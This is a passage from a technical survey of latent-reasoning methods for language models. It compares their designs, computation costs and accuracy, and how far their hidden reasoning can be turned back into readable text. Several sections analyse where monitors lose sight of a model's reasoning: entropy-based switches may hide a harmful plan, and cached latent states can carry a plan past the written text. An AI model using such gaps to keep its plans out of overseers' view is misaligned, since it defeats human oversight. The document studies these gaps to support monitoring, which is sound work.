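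Giving each latent token its own step makes the text easier to check, because a reader can trace an error to a particular vector. It also seems to help training. SELR's two-phase version scored 42.5% on GSM8k, compared with 38.0% when Zhao and colleagues removed the step-by-step loss from the first phase. But the number of steps a new question needs isn't known. Zhao and colleagues tried to train the model to stop by itself but found this very difficult, so they fixed the number of latent tokens in advance.

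Using decoding errors to train the latent tokens usually makes them easier to decode, and it can improve the answers too. Removing the explanation loss lowered SELR's average on image questions from 63.7% to 61.5%. But training this way can also lead the model to store text in the vectors only to help the decoder. A decoder trained afterwards on a fixed model can't change what the vectors contain, so whatever it recovers was already there. Its text is likely to be less accurate, though.

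## Keeping part of the reasoning as written text

Most attached decoders produce text that the reasoning model never receives as input, so deleting that text would not change the answer. Other designs from 2025 and 2026 feed written words back into the model, so it computes its later steps at least partly from text that a person can read.

### Text beside the loop and text inside it

Write *q* for the question, *z*(k) for the latent tokens of step k, and *y*(k) for the words of that step. Systems differ in what the next step can depend on:

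| Arrangement | What the next step can depend on |
|---|---|
| Text beside the loop | *q* and the latent tokens *z*(1) to *z*(k) |
| Text inside the loop | *q* and the words *y*(1) to *y*(k) |
| Mixed | *q*, the words of the written steps and the latent tokens of the others |

In SIM-CoT and SELR, a decoder computes text *y* from a latent vector *z*, and no later reasoning step uses *y*. If the decoder decodes a vector incorrectly as "3 × 4 = 13", the model still continues from the vector, so the reader sees a mistake that the model may never have made. In designs that feed the text back into the model, the next input contains "13", so the mistake can affect later reasoning.

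Text inside the loop also limits how much one step can pass to the next, because a short equation can hold far less information than a hidden state. Anything that doesn't fit in the text is lost unless the model can work it out again from the question.

This arrangement still doesn't prove that the model uses the words. The model may have found the answer while reading the question, as can happen with any written chain of thought. But the hidden part of one step can influence the next step only through words that the reader can also see.

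### Designs that write every step

Xiong, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *SuperThoughts*, keep every word of the reasoning and save computation by handling two tokens in each pass. Suppose the model is writing "6 × 12 = 72" and has got as far as "6 ×":

1. A compressor turns the embeddings of "6" and "×" into one vector. In the simpler version, it places the two embeddings end to end and multiplies them by a learned matrix.
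2. The main model takes this vector as its input and predicts the next token, "12".
3. A one-layer module receives "×", "12" and the main model's hidden state, and predicts the token after that, "=".
4. If the module gives its top token a high enough probability, the software keeps both new tokens and compresses them for the next pass. Otherwise, it discards the "=", feeds in "12" alone, and has the main model predict what follows.

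In the main experiments, the software kept the second token only when the module's confidence passed a threshold set between 0.999 and 0.99999. Rejecting the second token when confidence is lower is essential, because always accepting pairs lowered the accuracy of the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 21 points.

The compressed vectors need no decoder because the software builds each one from two tokens it has already written, so a reader sees an ordinary chain of thought. The one uncertainty is how well the model takes in both tokens of a pair. To help with this, Xiong and colleagues first train the compressor so that the hidden states after a pair match those the model would have after reading the two tokens separately.

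*CoLT* (Zhu and Sui, 2026) also produces a fully written solution, but a small decoder writes the steps. For each step, the main model produces one or more placeholder symbols called seed tokens. The last one, the trigger token, calls the decoder, which receives the hidden states at the seed tokens but not the question. The decoder has only one layer in the main experiments. It writes an equation, which replaces the seed tokens in the context, and the main model continues from there.

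The main model controls the switch by producing the trigger token. Zhu and Sui turned every equation in their arithmetic training data into a decoder call, so in practice the equations largely determine when the model switches. The decoder's errors train both networks, as in SIM-CoT.

A decoder that guesses part of an equation does less harm when the main model reads its text than when it sits outside the reasoning loop. If the decoder works out "72" from "6 × 12 =" by itself, the main model can use that "72" in its next steps, so the decoder is part of the reasoning system. Writing real words also simplifies reinforcement learning, because ordinary sampling from the decoder gives each chain a known probability without the added noise that soft tokens need.

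CoLT depends heavily on how solutions are divided into steps. The grade-school solutions divide neatly into equations, but solutions to the harder MATH problems have no marked steps, so Zhu and Sui treated every four tokens as a step. After supervised training, accuracy on MATH was less than a third of that of written reasoning. Zhu and Sui suggest that neighbouring tokens in these solutions often have little connection, which would make them hard to pack into one hidden state.

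### Designs that write part of the reasoning

*LaTER* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps nearly all of the reasoning, by length, as written text. The model begins with a stretch of latent tokens, then writes out a chain of thought that works through the solution and checks it. The latent stretches in the training data average 41 steps, while the trained model used about 10,600 steps in total per AIME problem. If its latent stretches were about as long as those in training, they made up less than 1% of the reasoning.

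One version of LaTER needs no training. It multiplies each hidden state by a fixed matrix, calculated from the model's embedding and unembedding tables, and feeds the result back into the model. The result has no known mixture weights to log. The software also projects each hidden state into the vocabulary, but only to decide when to switch to text. It switches when the top token is an end marker or when the entropy exceeds 7, which in nats is the entropy of an even spread over about 1,100 tokens. Readers can learn little from the projected words, because the early ones are often empty strings or line breaks.

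In the trained version, a learned projector replaces the matrix, and the model learns to end the latent stretch itself. For each training problem, a stronger model wrote a "solution intuition", a few sentences that outline the plan. The latent stretch has about half as many steps as the intuition has tokens. The model learns to write the solution as a copy of itself would after reading the intuition, but no part of the loss makes the latent tokens reproduce the intuition's text.

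The hidden 1% is therefore likely to include the choice of approach, which a monitor may want to see more than the thousands of steps that carry it out. So the share of the reasoning that stays written is a poor guide to how much a reader can follow. A developer could train a decoder on the hidden reasoning, though LaTER doesn't include one.

*SwiReasoning* (Shi, Asi and colleagues, 2025) alternates between latent blocks of soft tokens and blocks of text. At the start of each block, it stores the entropy of the next-token distribution as a reference. A latent block ends as soon as the entropy falls below this reference, while a text block ends when the entropy rises above it, but only after a minimum number of steps, which worked best at 512. The minimum prevents the model from leaving text whenever the entropy rises briefly.

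The software can log the weights of the soft tokens, as in Soft Thinking. But latent blocks begin when the model is uncertain, so they probably contain many of the broad mixtures that are hardest to read. The log also needs to cover the switches, because the visible token at the first step of a text block is only part of what the model receives. At that step, the software blends the embedding of the end-of-thinking marker into the input, with a weight of up to 30% in the best setting.

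SwiReasoning can also limit the number of switches to save tokens. Once the model has used half of its allowed switches, the software inserts the closing marker whenever a latent block ends. This encourages the model to answer without writing any reasoning after its last latent block.

LaTER switches from latent reasoning to text when entropy becomes very high, whereas SwiReasoning switches when entropy falls. HyRea, the method in *Learning to Reason over Continuous Tokens with Reinforcement Learning*, first trains the model on solutions in which embeddings replace the low-entropy steps, then uses reinforcement learning to improve the model's choice of when to switch.

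Hiding predictable steps seems safer for oversight than hiding uncertain ones, because a reader can often fill in a predictable step. But entropy measures how predictable the next token is, not how much the step matters. A model that has settled on a harmful plan could be very confident about the next word, so the harmful steps could be among those hidden.

*HybridCoT* (2025) keeps critical text such as mathematical operations and compresses "semantic reasoning" into latent tokens placed between the written parts. This protects the numbers, which Selective Latent Thinking showed are damaged most by compression. But the text may show a correct calculation while the reasons for doing it are in the latent tokens.

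Whether anyone can read the reasoning behind HybridCoT's latent tokens depends on where the tokens come from. Xiong and colleagues list HybridCoT among methods that write text first and then compress it. If so, a log could keep the original words. But the HybridCoT paper describes generating latent tokens in parallel over several iterations during training, which suggests that the model learns to produce them directly. In that case, there would be no original words to log.

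*SpiralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2025) alternates latent and written steps in a fixed order. In its training data, a group of latent tokens, five for arithmetic, replaces every other written step. At run time, the model starts with a latent group, then writes a step, and keeps alternating until it answers.

The model processes each latent group several times. After each pass, a small adapter converts the hidden states at the latent positions into new inputs for the same positions. The training loss compares the hidden state at the end of each latent group with that of a frozen model that has read the written step instead. CODI makes the same comparison at the colon, whereas this design makes it after every latent step.

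SpiralThinker has no decoder, but Piao and Park looked up the token embeddings nearest to each latent token in one problem. The first latent token was close to the multiplication sign, the third gradually came to match the correct intermediate result, and the last two often matched the marker that ends a latent step. These matches are encouraging, but they come from only one example.

In *Stoic Reasoner*, Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a model to work in two modes. In latent mode, it feeds hidden states back as inputs, as Coconut does. The researchers call these states "soft tokens", although they aren't mixtures of vocabulary embeddings. These latent tokens seem to form the lasting record of the reasoning. In local decoding mode, the model expands them into a few written steps, so the ability to decode them is part of the design.

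Xiong and colleagues also count Stoic Reasoner among the methods that write text first and compress it afterwards. By their account, each passage influences later steps only through its compressed version. A reader who saves the passages can follow the reasoning but can't tell which parts of each passage survive compression.

### One problem in three designs

Suppose a shop buys 6 boxes of 12 lamps, and 8 of the lamps are broken. It sells the rest for $5 each and spends $100 of the takings on rent. How much of the takings is left?

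The table uses invented traces and weights to show what a reader might see in CoLT, in an alternating scheme like SpiralThinker's, and with an entropy switch like SwiReasoning's. The entropy switch in this example has a minimum stay much shorter than 512 steps, because otherwise a model that began this problem in text would finish it in text.

| Step | CoLT | Alternating scheme | Entropy switch |
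|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 12 = 72 | Five latent tokens | 6 × 12 = 72 |
| 2 | 72 − 8 = 64 | 72 − 8 = 64 | Soft tokens, beginning with "minus" (52%) and "times" (48%) |
| 3 | 64 × 5 = 320 | Five latent tokens | 64 × 5 = 320 |
| 4 | 320 − 100 = 220 | 320 − 100 = 220 | 320 − 100 = 220 |
| Answer | 220 | 220 | 220 |

In CoLT, the main model produces a trigger token, and the decoder turns the hidden state there into "6 × 12 = 72". The main model then reads the question and this equation, and produces the next trigger token. If the decoder wrote "74" instead of "72", the next line would probably begin with 74. The reader sees every result that passes from one step to the next, but the main model could still have worked out a later result, such as 220, in a single pass at the start without showing it.

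In the alternating scheme, "72" and "320" appear in the text without any derivation. A reader can reconstruct the missing steps here because the question supplies the other numbers. Real SpiralThinker output has similar gaps. When asked for the total number of sheep in three cities, the model wrote only 2 × 80 = 160 and then the answer, 260. It computed the 80 and the final sum in latent steps.

With the entropy switch, the model writes the first step as text, then enters a latent block when it becomes uncertain how to continue. It returns to text once its confidence recovers. The log shows that "minus" and "times" had similar weights, but not why the model settled on "minus". Only the next line, which begins with 64, shows the reader that the model subtracted the broken lamps.

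Such gaps matter more when they hide a decision than when they hide arithmetic. Suppose the model is planning the sale and decides to sell the broken lamps too. In CoLT, the reader would see "72 × 5 = 360" straight after "6 × 12 = 72" and could object at once. The alternating scheme would show the decision only if it fell on a written step. The entropy switch would probably hide it, because the model would be choosing between two continuations at that point. The next written line would show the result of the decision but perhaps not the reason.

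In an example from Piao and Park, a model was asked whether amoebas can get cancer. It wrote that cancer arises from abnormal cell growth and division, produced a group of latent tokens, and then wrote that amoebas therefore cannot get it. Its text omits the key step in the reference solution, which is that amoebas are single-celled and have no tissues or organs for cancer to affect. The latent tokens may have contained this fact, or the model may have guessed, since the question had only two possible answers.

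### What later steps can reach in the cache

Information can pass from one latent stretch to the next without appearing in the written step between them. As the model processes a position, every layer caches vectors for it, which all later positions can use through attention. In the alternating scheme, the model can still use the five latent tokens of step 1 after it has written "72 − 8 = 64". Those tokens might contain the number 72, a plan for the rest of the problem, or the final answer.

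Ordinary written reasoning has such a cache too, but the text determines its contents. The software could delete the cache, run the model over the question and the written words again, and get the same vectors, apart from rounding errors. Once the model has received latent tokens that nobody recorded, the text is no longer enough to rebuild the cache.

| Design | Are the latent positions' states kept? | Can the question and text rebuild the cache? |
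|---|---|---|
| SuperThoughts | Yes, but they come from pairs of written tokens | Yes, with a record of which tokens formed pairs |
| CoLT | No, the decoded words replace the seed tokens | Yes |
| LaTER | Yes, the software passes them on to the written phase | No |
| SwiReasoning | Apparently, since no step in its switching method removes them | Only with a full log of the soft tokens and blended markers |
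| HybridCoT | Yes, latent and written tokens share one context | No |
| SpiralThinker | Yes, later text depends on the refined latent tokens | No |
| Stoic Reasoner | Apparently, since compressed latent tokens seem to replace longer text | No |

Korbak and colleagues argue that long chains of dependent steps must pass through words. Their argument therefore applies almost unchanged to SuperThoughts and CoLT, but not within LaTER's latent stretch. In the version without training, the best fixed length for that stretch was 50 to 60 steps, so the model made at least 50 full passes in a row without committing to a word. The thousands of written steps that follow can still reveal much, because any further long calculation has to pass through them. But they may carry out a plan that the model formed earlier and never wrote down.

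Deleting the latent states at each switch would close this route, but in LaTER it would also make the latent stretch useless. That stretch produces no text, so its results can reach the written phase only through its cached states, which is why Li and colleagues keep them. CoLT can discard its hidden states because the decoder has already written down the result, but the main model then needs an extra pass at each step to read the new words.

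## Measuring the computation saved and the accuracy kept

A count of latent tokens leaves out the extra pass CoLT runs to process its own equations. Papers on latent reasoning often report this count as the computation saved because it is easy to collect. A full measure would also include the number of sequential passes, the time each pass takes, the memory and training the system needs, and the computation required to produce text for anyone who wants to read the reasoning.

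### From token counts to seconds

A reasoning position holds one written or latent token. Written reasoning, Coconut and CODI all use one pass through the network per position, and the passes must run in sequence. Other systems update many positions at once. PCCoT, a parallel variant of CODI, revises all 24 of its latent tokens in each of three passes. FLaRe, from Ouali and colleagues, starts with eight random noise vectors and refines them together, using two passes per refinement step.

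Ouali and colleagues timed these methods on GSM8K using models with about 1 billion parameters, one graphics processor and one question at a time:

| Method | Accuracy | Passes before the answer | Tokens written | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without reasoning | 30.3% | 0 | 3.2 | 40 ms |
| Written reasoning | 59.3% | 24 | 27.6 | 267 ms |
| Coconut | 36.0% | 6 | 3.2 | 104 ms |
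| CODI | 55.6% | 6 | 6.2 | 136 ms |
| PCCoT | 54.1% | 3 | 1.2 | 69 ms |
| FLaRe, 2 steps | 57.4% | 4 | 2.2 | 68 ms |
| FLaRe, 20 steps | 59.1% | 40 | 2.2 | 461 ms |

CODI needs a quarter as many reasoning passes as written reasoning but still takes half the time, because every method has to read the question and write an answer, which takes about 40 ms even without reasoning. CODI also writes about six tokens after its latent ones, so it produces 12 latent and written tokens in total, compared with 28 for written reasoning.

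PCCoT is almost four times as fast as written reasoning but does more arithmetic. It updates 24 positions three times each, for a total of 72 updates, while the written chain makes about 24 and FLaRe with two steps makes 32. When a graphics processor handles one question at a time, it spends much of each pass loading the model's parameters from memory, so updating eight positions takes little longer than updating one. A FLaRe pass takes about 11 ms, compared with 9.7 ms for a written token. A busy server that processes many questions together has less idle capacity, so the speed advantage of these parallel methods could shrink.

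Extra computation can cancel the savings from a shorter chain of reasoning. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), a study of methods that end a written chain early, reports that one such method, DEER, cut the number of tokens but ran at only 0.52 to 0.71 times the speed of full written reasoning. DEER kept generating trial answers to decide whether to stop, and this took more time than generating the skipped tokens would have. A latent design that runs a gate, a compressor or a draft decoder at every step can have the same problem.

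### Memory and training

The cached vectors for each position also take up memory. In QwQ-32B, each position takes about 0.25 MB at 16-bit precision, so a chain of 6,500 tokens takes about 1.7 GB. Shortening such chains lets a server handle more users at once. The saving is tiny on grade-school arithmetic, where replacing 25 written tokens with six latent ones in Llama 3.2 1B frees about 0.6 MB. A separate 3-billion-parameter decoder, by comparison, adds about 6 GB.

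Suleymanzade and colleagues estimate training compute with the standard rule that a training step takes about six operations per parameter for each token, while running the model takes about two. Their average example has 55 question tokens, 25 reasoning tokens and 8 answer tokens, so training on written solutions processes 88 tokens per example. CODI and MUX process both the written version and a version with six latent tokens in place of the written reasoning. That makes 157 tokens in total, so each step takes about 1.8 times as much compute as training on written solutions alone. SIM-CoT's decoder raises that to about 2.1 times.

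These figures show roughly when the computation saved in answering questions makes up for the extra computation used in training. CODI and MUX process 69 extra tokens per training example, which takes 69 × 6 = 414 operations per parameter. Answering a question with six latent tokens instead of 25 written ones saves 19 × 2 = 38 operations per parameter. Each training example therefore adds as much computation as about 11 answered questions save. GSM8K-Aug, the usual training set, has 385,000 questions, so the model has to answer about 4.2 million questions to make up for one pass through it. The estimate doesn't include the training time lost by processing latent tokens one after another.

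### The cost of readable text

Suppose six latent tokens replace 35 written ones, and a decoder can turn them back into the full 35 tokens. Let *r* be the decoder's size relative to the main model and *f* the share of cases it decodes. Measured in passes of the main model, the cost is

total = 6 + *f* × *r* × 35

| Arrangement | Latent passes | Cost of the text | Total | Change from 35 written tokens |
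|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 6 | 0 | 6 | −83% |
| Equal-sized decoder, every case | 6 | 35 | 41 | +17% |
| Decoder a tenth the size, every case | 6 | 3.5 | 9.5 | −73% |
| Equal-sized decoder, 5% of cases | 6 | 1.75 | 7.75 | −78% |

An equal-sized decoder that writes out every case uses up the entire saving. The system breaks even when *f* × *r* is about 0.83.

Removing layers from the decoder doesn't reduce its computation proportionally, because it still has to score the whole vocabulary for every token. In Llama 3.2 1B, the table used for this scoring holds about a fifth of all parameters. A decoder with that table and just one of the model's 16 layers would have about a quarter of the model's parameters, so decoding 35 tokens would take about as much computation as nine passes through the full model.

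FLaRe reasons with a 1-billion-parameter model and uses a larger, 3-billion-parameter decoder to write the reasoning out as text. With 20 refinement steps, writing it out more than doubled the time per question, from 461 to 959 ms. The added half-second is almost twice the total time that ordinary written reasoning took. The text gave better answers (62.6% correct, compared with 59.1% when the model answered directly), but Ouali and colleagues use it only for analysis and training.

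SIM-CoT's decoder receives each latent token separately, so it could write all six steps in parallel. Each step averages about six tokens, so the reader would wait for roughly six rounds of decoding instead of 35, though the total computation would be the same. Vocabulary projection takes even less computation, about as much as 1.3 forward passes for six latent tokens in Llama 3.2 1B, but it gives lists of words instead of sentences.

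Who needs the text, and when, determines which of these costs matter:

- A monitor that has to stop a harmful action needs the text of every relevant case before the action happens, so decoding adds to the user's waiting time.
- An auditor can decode a sample overnight. Six latent tokens from Llama 3.2 1B take up only about 24 KB, so the operator can store them all and decide later which to decode, provided it also keeps the matching decoder.
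- A developer looking for errors may need to decode only the failures.

Decoding a 5% sample takes little compute, but the sample has only a 5% chance of including any particular incident. A system that needs to catch rare events in advance therefore needs enough compute to decode nearly everything.

### Results on short arithmetic

The most direct comparison of latent designs comes from Suleymanzade and colleagues. They trained models on GSM8K-Aug, whose solutions are short equations, and tested them on GSM8K:

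| Method | Reasoning tokens | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without reasoning | 0 | 19.1% | 30.9% | 38.3% | 39.5% |
| Written reasoning | About 25 | 44.1% | 61.6% | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| CODI | 6 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 60.8% | 61.1% |
| SIM-CoT | 6 | 42.6% | 56.1% | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| MUX | 6 | 48.1% | 56.7% | 65.0% | 68.1% |

MUX scores 4.0 points higher than written reasoning on GPT-2, the smallest and oldest model, but 4.9, 6.5 and 3.6 points lower on the Llama models. The MUX figures for the two largest models come from single runs, and the written-reasoning figures come from earlier papers, so small differences may not be reliable.

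On other test sets, MUX sometimes does better than written reasoning, even with larger models. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, the 8B model scored 80.1% with MUX and 73.1% with written reasoning. The 1B model scored lower with MUX than with written reasoning on all three of the other sets.

The size of the saving depends on how one counts. The paper reports 2.4 times fewer reasoning tokens than written equations and 5.9 times fewer than solutions in full sentences. But its estimate of training computation uses average lengths of 25 tokens for equations and 62 for full sentences, which give ratios of about 4.2 and 10.3. Including the eight answer tokens in both the written and latent totals lowers these to 2.4 and 5.0. The earlier example of 35 written tokens corresponds to the paper's figure of 5.9.

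The larger saving comes partly from a wordy baseline. When Llama 3.2 1B learned from solutions in full sentences, written reasoning scored 53.2% and MUX 50.3%. Written equations scored 61.6% with less than half the tokens. Switching from sentences to equations would therefore save a lot of computation and raise accuracy by about eight points without making any of the reasoning latent.

The written baselines in these tests are also weak compared with what the models can do. In *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 79.6% on GSM8K over 32 attempts after reinforcement learning on ordinary written reasoning. That is eight points above the written baseline in the table and almost 15 above MUX. The training methods differ too much for a fair comparison, but a claim that a latent design "matches written reasoning" can mean it matches a model that learned to write a few terse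 equations.

Baselines can differ even within one paper. The FLaRe paper reports that FLaRe keeps 97% of written reasoning's accuracy in a quarter of the time, based on scores of 57.4% for FLaRe and 59.3% for the written-reasoning model. In the paper's main comparison, the written-reasoning model scored 62.5%, which would make the share 92%.

Tests on short problems also don't show whether latent reasoning can continue for long. Ouali and colleagues ran several trained models with larger budgets than they had in training. CODI lost about a point when it used 12 latent tokens instead of six. PCCoT fell from 54.1% with three passes to 42.8% with twelve. FLaRe was more stable, losing no more than a point at 40 refinement steps, but its number of vectors stayed fixed at eight. QwQ-32B often writes thousands of tokens per problem. Compressing 6,500 of them at a ratio of ten would leave 650 latent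 tokens, about a hundred times CODI's six.

### Soft Thinking on long chains

Soft Thinking has results on much larger models, but it can save computation only by shortening the chain. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which trains latent models with reinforcement learning, treats this as a basic limit. It concludes that soft tokens can improve accuracy but can't match the large efficiency gains of other latent methods.

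Zhang and colleagues compared Soft Thinking with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6, averaging 16 written attempts per problem. The table shows averages over MATH-500, AIME 2024, GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. ("R1" stands for DeepSeek-R1, whose solutions trained the smaller models.)

| Model | Accuracy, written | Accuracy, soft | Tokens, written | Tokens, soft |
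|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 83.8% | 86.3% | 6,472 | 5,719 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.3% | 83.0% | 4,995 | 3,875 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 81.3% | 82.4% | 4,486 | 3,683 |

The savings range from 12% to 22%, but they are less certain than they look. The researchers tried a range of settings for Cold Stop, the rule that ends reasoning early, and reported the best results. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so a setting that happens to solve one more raises accuracy there by 3.3 points.

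They also counted tokens only in correct solutions, which can make a shorter method look longer. When they turned on Cold Stop for QwQ-32B on AIME 2024, the average length of all attempts fell from 12,991 to 11,445 tokens, but the average length of correct ones rose from 9,457 to 10,627. The model solved more of the hard problems with Cold Stop, and those need longer chains.

Wu and colleagues tested the method again on eight sets of mathematics, science and programming problems. They used the original software, the same temperature and a limit of 32,768 tokens. Their averages were:

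| Model | Sampled text | Greedy text | Soft Thinking | With Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5% | 71.6% | 72.1% | 79.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.4% | 82.6% | 80.1% | 83.0% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0% | 76.9% | 79.2% | 83.4% |

For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Soft Thinking scores slightly higher than written reasoning decoded greedily, but more than six points lower than written reasoning decoded with sampling. The comparison with sampling is more useful because most users run these models that way.

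The two groups got very different results from similar baselines. On AIME 2024, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 72.1% with sampled text in both papers. With Soft Thinking, it scored 76.7% in the original paper and 62.0% in Wu and colleagues' paper. Cold Stop, the method's stopping rule, may account for some of this gap. In the original experiments, QwQ-32B fell from 83.3% to 73.3% on the same benchmark without Cold Stop. Wu and colleagues describe a version that ends its reasoning only at the closing marker. If Cold Stop does contribute to the gap, the method's advantage depends heavily on a rule that needs tuning.

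Greedy decoding also saves tokens, which makes it harder to attribute Soft Thinking's savings to its mixtures. On programming problems, greedy text from QwQ-32B was 22% shorter than sampled text and Soft Thinking text was 16% shorter, although greedy decoding was less accurate (83.2% compared with 86.2%). Soft Thinking behaves much like greedy decoding, so some of its savings may have the same cause.

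### Soft tokens after reinforcement learning

Papers on reinforcement learning usually report pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts is correct. A high pass@32 is useful for training, or when a checker can pick out the right answer, but making 32 attempts takes 32 times the computation of making one.

*A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* gives both scores and average lengths for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on five sets of mathematics problems. GRPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method:

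| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written, no further training | 58.1% | 83.2% | 10,033 |
| Written, GRPO | 61.3% | 82.4% | 5,298 |
| Soft, no further training | 56.3% | 82.4% | 10,483 |
| Soft, SofT-GRPO | 61.4% | 85.2% | 6,517 |

SofT-GRPO is as accurate as ordinary GRPO with one attempt and almost three points more accurate with 32 attempts (pass@32), but its reasoning chains are 23% longer. In this comparison, reinforcement learning shortened the chains much more than soft tokens did. Zheng and colleagues report an average pass@32 gain of 2.19 points across three models of up to 7 billion parameters.

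*Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* also found its main benefit with 32 attempts, in models that trained with soft tokens and then returned to ordinary text. Zheng and colleagues are more critical of keeping soft tokens at run time, which they say improves pass@32 over ordinary GRPO but severely reduces average accuracy.

Multiplex Thinking reports larger gains on a single attempt. Tang and colleagues trained 1.5B and 7B R1-Distill-Qwen models and tested them on six math problem sets, averaging accuracy over 64 sampled attempts. The 7B model averaged 41.6% across the sets, compared with 37.7% after the same reinforcement learning on ordinary text. The gap was less than one percentage point for the 1.5B model. Wu and colleagues' training-free method reached 40.3% with the 7B model, so most of the advantage over ordinary text didn't require training on mixtures.

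These tests stopped every response at 4,096 tokens, a severe limit for such models. The untrained 1.5B model scored 10.2% on AIME 2024 with written reasoning. In *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, the same model scored 30.6% and averaged more than 16,000 tokens per problem. Under a tight limit, a method that writes shorter chains gains accuracy just by finishing more often. Tang and colleagues report shorter responses, which helps when tokens are limited, but the accuracy gain might be smaller with a higher limit.

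### Saving work by skipping the vocabulary

Soft Latent Thinking, the method in *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, tries to make each pass cheaper. Ordinary soft tokens require a score for every word in the vocabulary, about 150,000 in Qwen models. This method scores a much smaller set of learned vectors and mixes those instead. With *d* numbers in the hidden state, *V* words in the vocabulary and *K* learned vectors, the operations per step are

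full vocabulary scores = 2*dV*

scoring and mixing the learned vectors = 4*dK*

For *K* = 16,000, the second figure is almost five times smaller. But scoring the vocabulary is a small part of a pass, so decoding overall was only about 5% faster. When the server handled one request at a time, the gain shrank as the model grew, from 7% for a 1B model to 5% for a 3B model and 3% for an 8B model. An 8B model gained more with several requests at once, up to 26% in one test.

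The developer gets this small gain but loses an exact record in words. Each learned vector starts as the embedding of a token common in mathematical text, so a log could initially label the vector's weight with that token. Training then changes the vectors, and nothing in the method keeps them close to those embeddings. The paper reports only small changes, so the old labels may remain roughly right, but a developer would have to test this. Scoring the full vocabulary at every step for the log would take about 20% more projection work than an ordinary soft token requires.

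Accuracy on a single attempt is also lower. The 1.5B model averaged 57.3% on pass@1, four points less than with SofT-GRPO, though its pass@32 of 86.2% was the highest of all. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it scored 54.0% on one attempt, compared with 68.1% for the original model. Its learned vectors came from mathematical text and lacked much of the vocabulary of code.

The paper also includes a small test on Qwen3.5-9B. On AIME 2024, Soft Latent Thinking averaged 9,288 tokens, 60% fewer than the original model's 23,292. Pass@1 fell from 76.4% to 68.4%, while pass@32 was 93.3% for both. The comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the latent tokens, because the original model had no additional reinforcement learning. In the 1.5B experiments, reinforcement learning on ordinary text cut the length by almost half.

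### Limits on packing tokens together

Other designs save passes by packing several written tokens into one position. How a design packs them limits how much it can save:

| Design | Written tokens per pass of the main model | Additional work at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Latent-SFT | Two or four, depending on the span length | Mixing token embeddings |
| Selective Latent Thinking | Up to five in a compressed span, otherwise one | Drafting, checking and compressing |
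| SuperThoughts | One or two | A one-layer prediction module |
| CoLT | One equation for every two or more passes | A small decoder that writes every equation |
| SwiReasoning | One | Mixing embeddings and checking entropy |

The actual saving depends on how often a system reaches its limit. If SuperThoughts accepts its second token 60% of the time, it produces an average of 1.6 tokens per pass and cuts the number of passes by 37.5%, not counting the computation used by the prediction module. SwiReasoning, like Soft Thinking, has to save computation by shortening chains.

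Latent-SLT lost almost no accuracy when pushed closer to the limit, but SuperThoughts lost up to 21 points. CoLT's saving on MATH is of little use because its accuracy there was so low.

### Results on larger models

There is little evidence of strong compression above 8 billion parameters. Suleymanzade and colleagues trained their 3B and 8B models only on short equations because full-sentence solutions required more resources than they had. Among trained designs, *A\*-Thought-V2* uses the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, but its responses were only 16% shorter than with ordinary text.

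Such modest savings should be compared with those from methods that shorten text without hiding it. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) adds tokens to the vocabulary, each standing for a longer piece of text, so the reasoning remains fully written. It reports 8.1% fewer tokens on average for three models with 30 to 70 billion parameters. The same training without the new tokens left the length almost unchanged. With the new tokens, the time per problem fell by 14.1% for QwQ-32B, 13.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 4.4% for R1-Distill-Llama-70B.

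For QwQ-32B, that time saving is similar to the 12% token saving Zhang and colleagues report for Soft Thinking on mathematics and science. The benchmarks and measures differ, so the figures don't show which method is faster. But the new vocabulary tokens need no decoder, and a reader can expand each one into its exact words.

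## Testing whether the reasoning text can be recovered

A vocabulary token that stands for a fixed phrase has one correct expansion. A latent token has no such dictionary entry, so a tester has to show that text decoded from it matches the reasoning more often than chance would explain. Dilgren and Wiegreffe carried out a detailed test of this kind on Coconut and CODI models built from GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. It has four steps:

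1. Check that the model needs its latent tokens.
2. Search the tokens for a known correct solution.
3. Run the same search for solutions that shouldn't be there, to measure chance.
4. Try to read the tokens without knowing the solution.

### Checking that the model needs its latent tokens

If a model gives the same answer without its latent tokens, text decoded from them can't explain that answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether models need these tokens by stopping the reasoning early. They inserted the end-of-reasoning marker after zero to five latent tokens, instead of the usual six, and recorded each answer. For example, if the answers after zero to six tokens are 12, 15, 70, 40, 70, 70 and 70, the model first reaches its final answer after two tokens, but the answer stays the same only from the fourth token on, which is 67% of the way through the reasoning.

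They used GSM8K-Aug for arithmetic, and ProsQA and the similar PrOntoQA for logic puzzles. The table shows how much of the reasoning the models needed, on average, before their answers were stable:

| Model | Reasoning | GSM8K-Aug | ProsQA | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Written | 99.3% | 97.7% | 47.1% |
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 69.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 53.6% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
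| Llama 3.2 1B | Written | 90.6% | 74.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Coconut | 22.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CODI | 37.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

On the logic puzzles, the latent models had almost always settled on an answer before the first latent token. At each branch in a PrOntoQA puzzle, the correct category is the one that belongs to more categories, and the text mentions it more often, so a model can count mentions instead of reasoning. On arithmetic, the models did use their latent tokens, though Coconut on Llama needed little more than one of its six tokens.

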